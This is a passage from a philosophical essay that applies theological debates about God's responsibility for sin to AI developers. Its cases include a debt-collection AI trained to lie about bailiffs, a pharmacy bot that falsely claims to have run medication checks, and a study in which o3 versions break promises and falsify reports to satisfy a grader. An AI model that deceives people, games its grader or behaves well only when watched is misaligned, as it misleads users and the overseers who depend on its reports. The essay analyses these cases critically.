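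Xu (2023), in *A Theological Account of Artificial Moral Agency*, stresses that God creates out of nothing, while human beings create out of something. For many AI systems, that something includes an enormous amount of human writing, lies and threats included. Some of a system's faults therefore began outside the company that built it. This reduces the engineers' responsibility only a little, because they chose to train the system on that writing.

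Many theologians also believed that Judas could not have acted unless God sustained him at that moment. A company that runs an AI system on its own computers is in a roughly similar position, since it powers every response and can switch the system off. But if the company has let people download the system, they can run it on their own machines, and the company cannot stop them.

God also knows and decides with one mind. At a company, an engineer may notice that a system sometimes invents drug doses, and a manager who has not heard about it may later sell the system to a hospital. No one person both knew of the danger and made the sale, but the company may still be to blame for working in a way that kept the warning from reaching the manager.

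Sceptical theists can trust God to have good reasons they cannot see because they already believe he is perfectly good, but nobody has similar grounds for trusting a company. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic calls the constitution "no doubt flawed in many ways", and in the constitution itself it concedes that a wiser civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

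Finally, some theologians think that God's commands create moral obligations. A company can give its system rules, but it cannot make an act right by ordering it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, observes that Claude's constitution gives Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes" final authority, above the businesses that deploy Claude and the people who use it. This ranking only determines whose instructions take priority.

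### Which answers carry over

Some of the theologians' answers depend heavily on these assumptions, and others hardly at all.

| Earlier answer | What it needs | Does it carry over to an engineering team? |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited defect | The maker gave the agent, or someone whose guilt it shares, a sound start | Rarely, because most trained systems have no sound start to fall from |
| Moral necessity | Nothing about the maker, only an agent with a will | Yes, as a test of the agent, but it does not excuse whoever gave the agent a bad will |
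| Foreknowledge | A maker who cannot be wrong | No, because engineers' forecasts can fail, though what they expected affects their own blame |
| Middle knowledge | A maker who knows what each possible agent would do but does not control it | Partly, because engineers choose among tested versions, but they also shaped those versions |
| Permission | A maker who could prevent the evil and did not start or aim at it | Yes, if the team knew of a risk, but it still needs a good reason for not preventing the harm |
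| Acquisition | A maker who creates each act directly | No, because the system's own workings produce its responses |
| Greater good | A maker who is good, knows the results and has the right to impose the costs | Only as an ordinary argument about benefits and harms, which outsiders can check |
| The novelist | A maker who creates the agent and its acts together | No, because engineers release a system into situations they did not write, where it can hurt real people |

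Augustine's account of inherited defect fits AI especially badly. In his account, a good condition comes first and is then corrupted, but engineers typically train a language model first to predict human writing of every kind and only later to be honest and helpful. A model that keeps some faults from that writing is more like a child raised by thieves than like someone who took part in a theft. The closest parallel to the fall is a customer training a well-behaved model further on bad material, though in that case the customer corrupts the model, whereas Adam corrupted himself.

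Testing gives engineers something like middle knowledge. They can put a model in a simulated accounts department, give it a chance to steal, and see what it does without risking real money. Adams asked what could make it true that Saul would have besieged Keilah, since Saul never did. The question is easier to answer for a computer program, because the program and its input determine what it would do, or how likely each response is if the program includes a random step.

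This would not have satisfied Molina, who wanted truths about choices that nothing settles beforehand. In his account, God also could not control the facts God consulted, while engineers keep changing a model until they like its test results. And the tests cover only some of the situations in which the model will be used.

A more modest version of the greater-good defence still applies to engineers. If self-driving taxis kill fewer people than human drivers do, that is a good reason to allow them on the road. But it does not excuse a company for a fault it could have fixed cheaply while keeping all the benefits. Edwards would not have let engineers use his defence, because he thought only God had the wisdom and the right to arrange wrongdoing for a good end.

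### The God who takes risks

Open theists describe a maker who is more like an engineering team. They think God cannot both respect people's libertarian freedom and guarantee what they will freely do, so he took the risk that many of them would reject him (*Open Theism*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On the usual version of this view, God even risks failing in his purpose, because success depends on what people choose (Rissler 2006, *Open theism*).

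The philosopher Edwin Curley thinks that a God who gave people freedom without knowing how they would use it would be reckless. Vicens (2012) examines his argument in *Divine Determinism*. Curley accepts that people can admire risk-taking, but not when the risk-taker consciously and unjustifiably disregards what might go wrong. Such a God risked a Hitler, a Stalin or a Pol Pot murdering millions, and Curley doubts that these men's freedom was worth it.

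Vicens thinks he could have put this more strongly. For all God knew before creation, the people he made would take every chance to do evil and wipe out the human race long before any of his purposes came about. God could have stepped in to prevent this, but he could not have made people love him freely.

Thomas Flint makes a similar point by comparing God to a parent with two options. She can put her daughter in circumstances in which she knows the girl will freely become a good and happy woman, though perhaps after many struggles. Or she can do what seems best, knowing only what is likely, and hope it works out. Flint would choose the first option without hesitation, and he calls the claim that the second is better "just short of absurd".

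An open theist can reply that the first option does not exist. Flint himself says that real parents have only the second, and that this can be terrifying. If middle knowledge is impossible, God has only the second option too. People have children anyway because they value them, and God might create free people for the same reason. Vicens finds this reply promising but does not rely on it, because it raises hard questions about how to weigh the value of free creatures against the harm they may do.

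Open theists might also say that God understands human nature so well that the risk of disaster was tiny. Curley answers that talk of a risk-taking God would then be "so much bluster". Vicens adds that if human nature made people that predictable, they would have very little libertarian freedom to value.

Engineers can use part of the open theist's reply. They also lack Flint's first option, since nobody can train an AI system that is certain to behave well. But unlike parents deciding whether to have a child, engineers can test a system in simulated use before deciding whether to release it. They can then run more tests, release it to a few hundred people first, or not release it at all.

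Hunt (1999), in *Perfection at Risk?*, points out that knowledge alone can remove a risk. His example is a game show in which a contestant wins whatever is behind the curtain she picks. She could guarantee that she wins a car by having one put behind every curtain, or by finding out which curtain already hides one. In the same way, a team cannot call a danger unavoidable if another month of testing would have revealed it.

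Hunt also complains that John Sanders, a leading open theist, ignores who bears the risk. God may be disappointed, but human beings may lose their eternal happiness. The complaint is at least as serious when made against a company. A company risks its money and reputation on a self-driving taxi, while a pedestrian risks her life without having agreed to. Parents, by contrast, usually take risks for the sake of the child who will live with the results.

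Mullins and Sani (2021), in *Open Theism and Risk Management*, think open theists should stop dwelling on how much risk God takes and explain how he manages it. They imagine a God who has a contingency plan for every possible free act and steps in if history heads towards a "dark timeline" in which nobody becomes his friend. They take living cells as a model, because cells have back-up systems and ways of catching and correcting their own mistakes. Safety engineers use many similar methods.

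Open theists disagree about how often God could step in. According to Grössl (2025), in *Providence as "Responsible Risk-Taking"*, the stricter ones think freedom is not genuine if God can take it back whenever someone misuses it. In their view, God loses much of his power to intervene as free creatures multiply. Grössl suggests that God could have intervened far more easily when our ancestors were few and only slightly free.

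Engineers who fail to stop a dangerous system can hardly excuse themselves by saying they respected its freedom, unless that freedom is valuable enough to justify the danger to other people. But Grössl's point about timing does apply to them. A system is much easier to correct before release than when it is handling a hundred million requests a day. At that volume, even a one-in-a-million fault occurs about a hundred times a day.

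Curley's charge of recklessness applies more strongly to some engineering teams than to the God of open theism. God's defenders can say that he knew everything there was to know about the risk and had no safer way to make free people, but a team that skipped an obvious test can't make either defense.

### Dividing responsibility between intellect and will

Philosopher David Danks and computing professor Mike Kirby apply medieval theology to AI in *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, published in The Conversation. They imagine a self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian at a crossing on its way to pick up a passenger. It can look as if nobody is responsible, because the developers often could not have predicted exactly what the taxi would do, and the taxi almost certainly lacks abilities that moral agents need, such as the ability to shape its own values.

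Danks and Kirby borrow a distinction from Aquinas and later medieval thinkers. The intellect works out which actions are reasonable, and the will chooses among them. On a rainy day, a man uses his intellect to decide that he should take an umbrella, and his will picks the red one over the blue one. Developers supply an AI system's "intellect" when they select its learning methods and abilities. The system seems to have a "will" when it picks a response within those limits.

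If the developers wrote down how the taxi should behave at crossings, the accident comes from its intellect, and the developers are responsible. But if someone painted the crossing in an unusual way, or the taxi learned something the developers did not intend, the accident comes mainly from its will, and the taxi is responsible. Danks and Kirby do not fully agree about what should follow, for example whether the company would be liable.

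One objection is that this division rewards developers for leaving behaviour unspecified. Suppose two companies' taxis each hit someone at an oddly painted crossing. The first company had written a rule for such crossings but got it slightly wrong, and the second had never thought about them. By this test, the first company is responsible for its taxi's accident, but the second taxi is itself responsible, although its company took less care. A company could even reduce its responsibility by testing less, because more of what its taxis did would then surprise it.

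Danks and Kirby could answer that they are only describing where the behaviour came from, and that developers have a separate duty to think about unusual crossings. That would remove the reward for carelessness, but who was at fault would then depend mostly on that duty. They also seem to assume that the more responsible the taxi is, the less responsible its developers are, although two parties can both be fully to blame for the same harm.

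Xu avoids rewarding developers in this way. Reformed theologians called God the archetype, or original pattern, and human beings the ectype, or copy. Xu extends the idea by treating AI systems as copies of human beings. People pass on some of their moral values to what they make, but because they cannot create as God does, their products have only partial moral agency. The people who design and use a system are always responsible. A church might use an automated system to send worried members a daily Bible verse, but its ministers would still answer for those members' care.

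This argument relies too heavily on how a thing came into existence. Parents also make children out of something, and the children grow up to be full moral agents. Xu's better argument is that moral decisions are personal, while machines apply the same standards to everyone. But that argument depends on what machines can do, and a better machine might do more. Xu also leaves it unclear how to divide responsibility when one company trains a system, another adapts it and a third deploys it.

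Makers may have duties to what they make, as well as to the people it might hurt. Madero suggests that people who created AI systems that could suffer would take on something like God's responsibility for the risk of evil. What is made might also have duties to its maker, since many believers think they owe God thanks and obedience because he made them. But if being made were enough to create that duty, a sufficiently intelligent AI system would owe its engineers the same. Few people would accept that, so a believer's duty to God probably rests on something more, such as his goodness.

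### Can current systems be blameworthy?

It is not clear that any current AI system can deserve blame. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes three conditions for free will, which many people think blame requires. The system must pursue goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires, have alternatives to choose from, and control its actions through those beliefs and desires. List thinks a deterministic program could meet all three, and he leaves open whether any current system does. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, cannot be responsible for anything. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and Keshet thinks a model's words have meaning only in the same borrowed way. Keshet also denies that a model makes a choice when it picks each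 word at random from a list of likely ones, as models often do. That is right, but List does not claim that randomness is choice. The argument about borrowed meaning is more serious, but it needs more support than the fact that people designed the model, because theologians think that God designed us and that our thoughts still mean something to us. Keshet's main support is that models learn statistical patterns among words with little or no contact with the things the words describe. That is a good reason to doubt that words mean anything to a system that has only ever handled text, but a weaker reason to doubt it of a system that acts in the world and learns from the results.

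If an AI system could deserve blame, people would also want to know whether it acted from a character of its own. Askell and colleagues hope that Claude's character can be its own. They observe that everyone's character comes from somewhere, and hope that Claude's choices can be its own if they coherently and rationally express values it endorses. This is close to Baker's view that a person who is satisfied with his will can be responsible for it even if someone else caused it.

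But Diana could have designed Ernie to be satisfied with whatever character she gave him. Similarly, Askell and colleagues do not treat Claude's endorsement of their document as strong evidence that they got it right, because training on the document helped produce the endorsement. They list several Claude models among its authors, but Anthropic trained those models too. An endorsement would be stronger evidence if the model sometimes withheld it and its makers had not trained it to agree.

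### Colleagues, users, regulators and courts

Unlike God, an engineer has colleagues, who can point out a mistake, refuse to approve a release, or tell a newspaper what the company is hiding. Users can report faults that no tester thought of. Regulators can demand tests before a product goes on sale. Courts can make a company hand over its messages and make its managers testify under oath about who knew what.

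Others besides the developer may share the blame. A hospital may use a system for a purpose its developer has forbidden, or a user may spend hours tricking it into helping with a fraud. Danks and Kirby compare users, managers and regulators with the monarchs and other authorities who limited what medieval people could do. But regulators and courts can restrict the makers as well as the system, which the comparison leaves out.

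An engineering team can learn from other people, so it has duties that an all-knowing God could not have. A team that ignores its staff or makes it hard for users to report problems can be to blame for not knowing something it could easily have found out. It also cannot rely on Calvin's advice to accept that the matter is beyond human understanding. If its engineers do not understand what their system did, they can say so and let other people investigate.

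Courts can also order a company to pay without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. In many countries, a manufacturer, however careful, may have to compensate people injured by its defective product. An injured pedestrian can therefore sue the company without first establishing whether the taxi had a will. In the Bible, Job complains that he has no such recourse against God, because no umpire stands between them who could lay a hand on them both.

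## Four AI cases judged step by step

Two of the four cases below are invented, and two come from tests of real AI systems. In each, the questions theologians asked about Judas apply first to the system, then to its maker, and finally to how to divide the blame between them. It is doubtful that any current system can deserve blame, but the verdicts on systems here, and words such as "lie" and "want", assume for argument's sake that one can.

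### A debt collector built to lie

A firm that buys old debts trains an AI system to phone the people who owe them. The system makes thousands of practice calls, and the training program scores each call by how much the debtor agrees to pay. The engineers notice that debtors agree to pay the most when the system tells them that bailiffs are coming in the morning. This is false, but the engineers reward the lie until the system tells it in almost every call. The system then phones a widow, who borrows from her sister to pay.

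The system knows that nobody has sent bailiffs, and it would tell the truth if it were willing. Its inability is moral by Edwards's test and does not excuse the system. If the firm had instead filled its records with false bookings, the system would have repeated them in good faith, like the nurse who could not read the label.

Firms often start from a general model that another company has trained, so the system may once have been fairly honest. Augustine would still not blame the system, because the firm corrupted it.

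The questions about the maker are easy to answer. The firm knew about the lie, could have trained an honest caller, and ran the system on its own computers during the call. It also wanted the lie as a means to the money, like the landlord who turned off the heating so that his tenants would leave.

The firm resembles Diana, who made Ernie because she wanted a friend betrayed. But Diana knew exactly what Ernie would do and when, while the firm knows only that its system will tell this lie to nearly everyone. This matters because Turner's principle excuses an agent only if someone arranged the act knowing that the arrangement would determine it. If the system lies in 98 calls out of 100, the firm does not quite know that it will lie to the widow, so the principle would not excuse the system. It would be odd, though, if the system were guilty because its engineers were slightly unsure of success.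 Turner could extend the principle to makers who only make an act very likely, but he would then have to explain why a strict upbringing does not excuse people too.

Ernie also had thirty years to meet people Diana had not chosen for him and to think about what sort of man he was, whereas the debt collector started making calls straight after training. Someone who thinks blame requires a real chance to have become different could therefore blame Ernie and excuse the system, even though both did the wrong their designers wanted.

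The firm might point to a staff manual that forbids lying, much as Calvin distinguished what God decrees from what he commands. But Edwards allowed only God to arrange a sin, and the firm's purpose was no better than its system's. The firm is fully to blame, regardless of how much blame the system deserves. The widow can fairly reproach the system for lying, but the firm is in a poor position to do so.

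### A model that guesses when it does not know

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them difficult factual questions and measures how often they answer wrongly when they should have admitted that they did not know. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this measure, the hallucination rate, as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and questions the model did not attempt.

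The lowest rate on that page is 4 per cent, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at its high effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, gives a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. For every 1,000 questions that each model fails to answer correctly, the figures are:

| Model | Wrong answers | Partial answers or no attempt |
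|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 590 | 410 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40 | 960 |

These figures are not per 1,000 questions asked. GPT-6.2 Astra can answer many questions correctly, which leaves fewer to guess at, but that cannot make up the difference between it and Argon. Even if Argon never gave a correct answer, it would give only 40 wrong ones per 1,000 questions asked. GPT-6.2 Astra would have to answer about 93 per cent of the questions correctly to give that few wrong answers, and the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis lists for any model is 68 per cent.

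A wrong answer can be a bluff or a sincere mistake. A student may write the wrong date for a battle because she is sure of it, or because she would rather write something than leave a blank. The hallucination rate counts both kinds of error. Edwards would blame a model that bluffs, because it could have admitted its ignorance if it had been willing to, whereas a sincerely mistaken model cannot admit ignorance it has not noticed. Telling the model that wrong answers lose marks could help distinguish the two. If it then left many more questions blank, it had probably been able to tell that it was unsure.

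Artificial Analysis published the 59 per cent figure when it covered the model's release, so the figure does not show what OpenAI knew beforehand. But OpenAI had measured the same kind of fault in an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that the launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent, then 2 per cent later the same day. OpenAI's figures are not comparable with Artificial Analysis's, but they show that the company was watching for the problem. Since 17 November, anyone who sells GPT-6.2 Astra has also been able to read the 59 per cent figure.

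OpenAI could hardly argue that strong models have to guess this much, because Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11 per cent and the best net score on the test, which deducts marks for wrong answers. Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on a general index of ability, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. OpenAI may not know how Google did this. That would be a better excuse than a shortage of time, but it would not explain why OpenAI released the model before finding out.

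Whether a developer wills the guessing or only permits it depends on how it trained the model. Artificial Analysis (2025) complained that most tests reward right answers without penalising wrong ones, which encourages models, and the companies that train them, to attempt everything. Imagine a model that knows the answers to 600 questions out of 1,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others:

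| What the model does | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score if each wrong answer costs a mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only what it knows | 600 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Guesses the rest | 640 | 360 | 640 | 280 |

A developer who trains the model to raise the first kind of score wants it to guess, because guessing earns 40 extra marks. He does not want the 360 wrong answers and would be glad if they all turned out right, so he wills the guessing and permits the errors. This is a weak defence, because most of the guesses are wrong. A doctor who prescribes at random for patients she cannot diagnose could defend herself the same way, since she too wants only the occasional cure.

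A developer who never rewarded guesses, but found the habit in the finished model and released it anyway, permits both the guessing and the errors. He still needs a good reason, and might say that the model is very useful and that people can check its answers. That reason is fair when a programmer will run the code and see whether it works, but poor when a patient asks about a dose and can't tell a guess from knowledge, unless the developer has at least warned her.

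### The version that passed every test

A team wants an AI system to answer customers' questions for a chain of pharmacies. It trains ten versions and tests each in 1,000 practice conversations. Nine versions falsely tell at least one customer that they have checked for dangerous combinations of medicines. The tenth never does, so the team releases it.

A perfect record over 1,000 conversations does not show that the version never lies. If it lies in a proportion *p* of all conversations, and the practice conversations are independent and typical of real ones, its chance of getting through all 1,000 without a lie is (1 − *p*)^1000. To find the largest *p* that would still give it a 5 per cent chance:

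(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

So the team can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the version lies in at most about 0.3 per cent of conversations, or about 3,000 in a million. The true number might be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show this.

Picking the best of ten versions makes the problem worse, because the chosen one may simply have been lucky. If all ten lied in 0.3 per cent of conversations, each would have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect record, and the chance of at least one perfect record would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident about a version chosen this way, the team has to allow for a lying rate of up to about 0.53 per cent, or some 5,300 lies in a million conversations.

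Molina's God also chooses among possible agents by looking at what each would do, but he knows what each would do in every situation. He would know that this version would lie to a particular customer on a particular afternoon, and he could have a pharmacist answer her instead. The team has seen what each version does in 1,000 situations and can only estimate the rest.

Not knowing which customers will hear a lie doesn't excuse the team. A brewer who knows that 3,000 of her million bottles may contain glass cannot defend herself by saying she didn't know which ones.

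The team trained all ten versions, so it has to answer for their characters as well as for its choice among them, like the man who beat his puppy until it bit. If the pharmacies had bought ten finished versions from other companies, they would be more like Molina's God and would answer mainly for their choice.

Being chosen did not change the version. It would have had the same character if the team had never trained the other nine, so it has no more excuse than the customs officer the smuggler picked because he would take a bribe. It tells the truth in the vast majority of conversations, which suggests that it can, though perhaps not in the rare conversations where it lies.

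Of the four systems, this one is the most like Adam, because it seems to have started out nearly sound. But Adam had no fault until he fell, while this version was already disposed to lie in certain conversations when the team released it.

The team wants none of the lies, so it only permits them. Its reason for permitting them looks weak, because the risk would be easy to reduce. About three million practice conversations without a lie would bring the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on a single version's lie rate down to one in a million. More simply, the team could have ordinary software record whether a check took place and show the customer the result.

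Even three million perfect conversations would prove little if the version behaved well only because it thought that someone was marking it.

### A trait that grew during training

In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another program, scores a system's attempts at a task, and the system learns from those scores. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the system's behaviour whether it has learned to do what they want or to do whatever scores well.

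*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They made pairs of copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented news articles, memos and textbooks. The honesty test used the earliest and latest versions. In each pair, one copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

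Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it could not finish its programming task without it. Over about 300 attempts in each condition, the copies broke their promise this often:

| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

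A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. When the conflict in the documents was between two of these other parties, the results changed much less between versions, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever they read.

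The evidence comes from only one training run, and on two of the four main programming tests the increase was smaller and less certain. The figures also describe unfinished versions, not the o3 that OpenAI released.

The late version kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Edwards judged people by their dispositions, so he would give it little credit for promises kept for the sake of a reward. He would blame it for the promises it broke, since it could have kept them had it been disposed to.

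In some ways the trait resembles original sin. Each version starts with the previous version's parameters, so the late version inherited much of its character without choosing any of it. The trait also shows up in many kinds of task. But Augustine's account requires a good original state, and the early version already broke its promise well over 40 per cent of the time before it read any of the invented documents. If some still earlier version was honest, it changed because of the training program, not by its own choice.

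Habit may be a closer comparison. The late version tends to do what the grader rewards, partly because of what earlier versions did and were rewarded for. Libertarians often blame a man who can no longer stop lying if his own earlier lies formed the habit. But such a man could usually have seen what he was becoming, and he decided which lies to repeat. The early version did not decide which of its attempts the training program would reinforce.

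OpenAI's engineers wanted a model that was good at its tasks, and the trait seems to have been a side effect. They resemble the lock-keeper who made the river rise, because they set up the process that produced the trait. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) suggests that the trait may be hard to train away, because an honest model and one that pleases its grader can look identical while a grader is watching. Punishing misbehaviour, the usual remedy, may then change only what the model believes graders want.

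This is a problem for Pereboom, who wants to replace deserved punishment with punishment that improves character. A boy whose parents punish him for lying may become honest, or he may learn to lie only when they are out.

The study alone is little reason to blame OpenAI, because nobody could have measured the trait without training a model that might have it. OpenAI would be to blame if it released later models without checking for the trait, or if it found the trait and ignored it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement, but a developer ought to follow up such reports.

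### What six judges would decide

The historical thinkers never considered machines, so these verdicts extend their principles to AI. The Mu'tazilite in these cases follows the school of Basra, which held that a strong motive never takes away the power to do the opposite.

| Is the system to blame? | Lying debt collector | Guessing model | Version that passed the tests | Model that pleases its grader |
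|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustinian | No, because the firm corrupted it | No, if it never had what it needed to be honest | Perhaps, if it was once sound and could have stayed so | No, because no tested version was sound |
| Edwardsian | Yes, because it lacks only the will to be honest | Yes for bluffs, no for sincere mistakes | Yes, for each lie | Yes, and it earns little credit for the promises it keeps |
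| Molinist | No, if its training settled the lie | Only if it could freely have admitted ignorance | Only if nothing settled the lie, but being chosen is no excuse | Only if its leaning towards the grader left it free to resist |
| Mu'tazilite | Yes, if it had the power to tell the truth | Only if it meant to mislead | Yes, if it could have told the truth and meant to mislead | Yes, if it had the power to keep its promise |
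| Ash'arite | Yes, because it lies willingly | Yes, if it guesses willingly | Yes, for each willing lie | Yes, because it does what it wants |
| Follower of Pereboom | No, but the firm should retrain it | No, but it should learn to admit ignorance | No, but the team should find the fault and correct it | No, and punishment may only teach it to please the punisher |

The judges disagree much less about the makers than about the systems. All six would condemn the debt-collection firm, although the Augustinian acquits its system and the Edwardsian convicts it. They could also agree that OpenAI needs a good reason for selling a model that guesses so often, whether or not the model is bluffing. The pharmacy team is responsible for a risk it could easily have reduced, and the developers of o3 are responsible for what they do now that they know about the trait.

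Pereboom's follower only partly agrees with the others. He thinks that if determinism is true, neither the firm's managers nor their system deserves blame in the basic sense. But he can still say that the managers acted badly, and that they should be stopped from doing it again and made to repay the widow.
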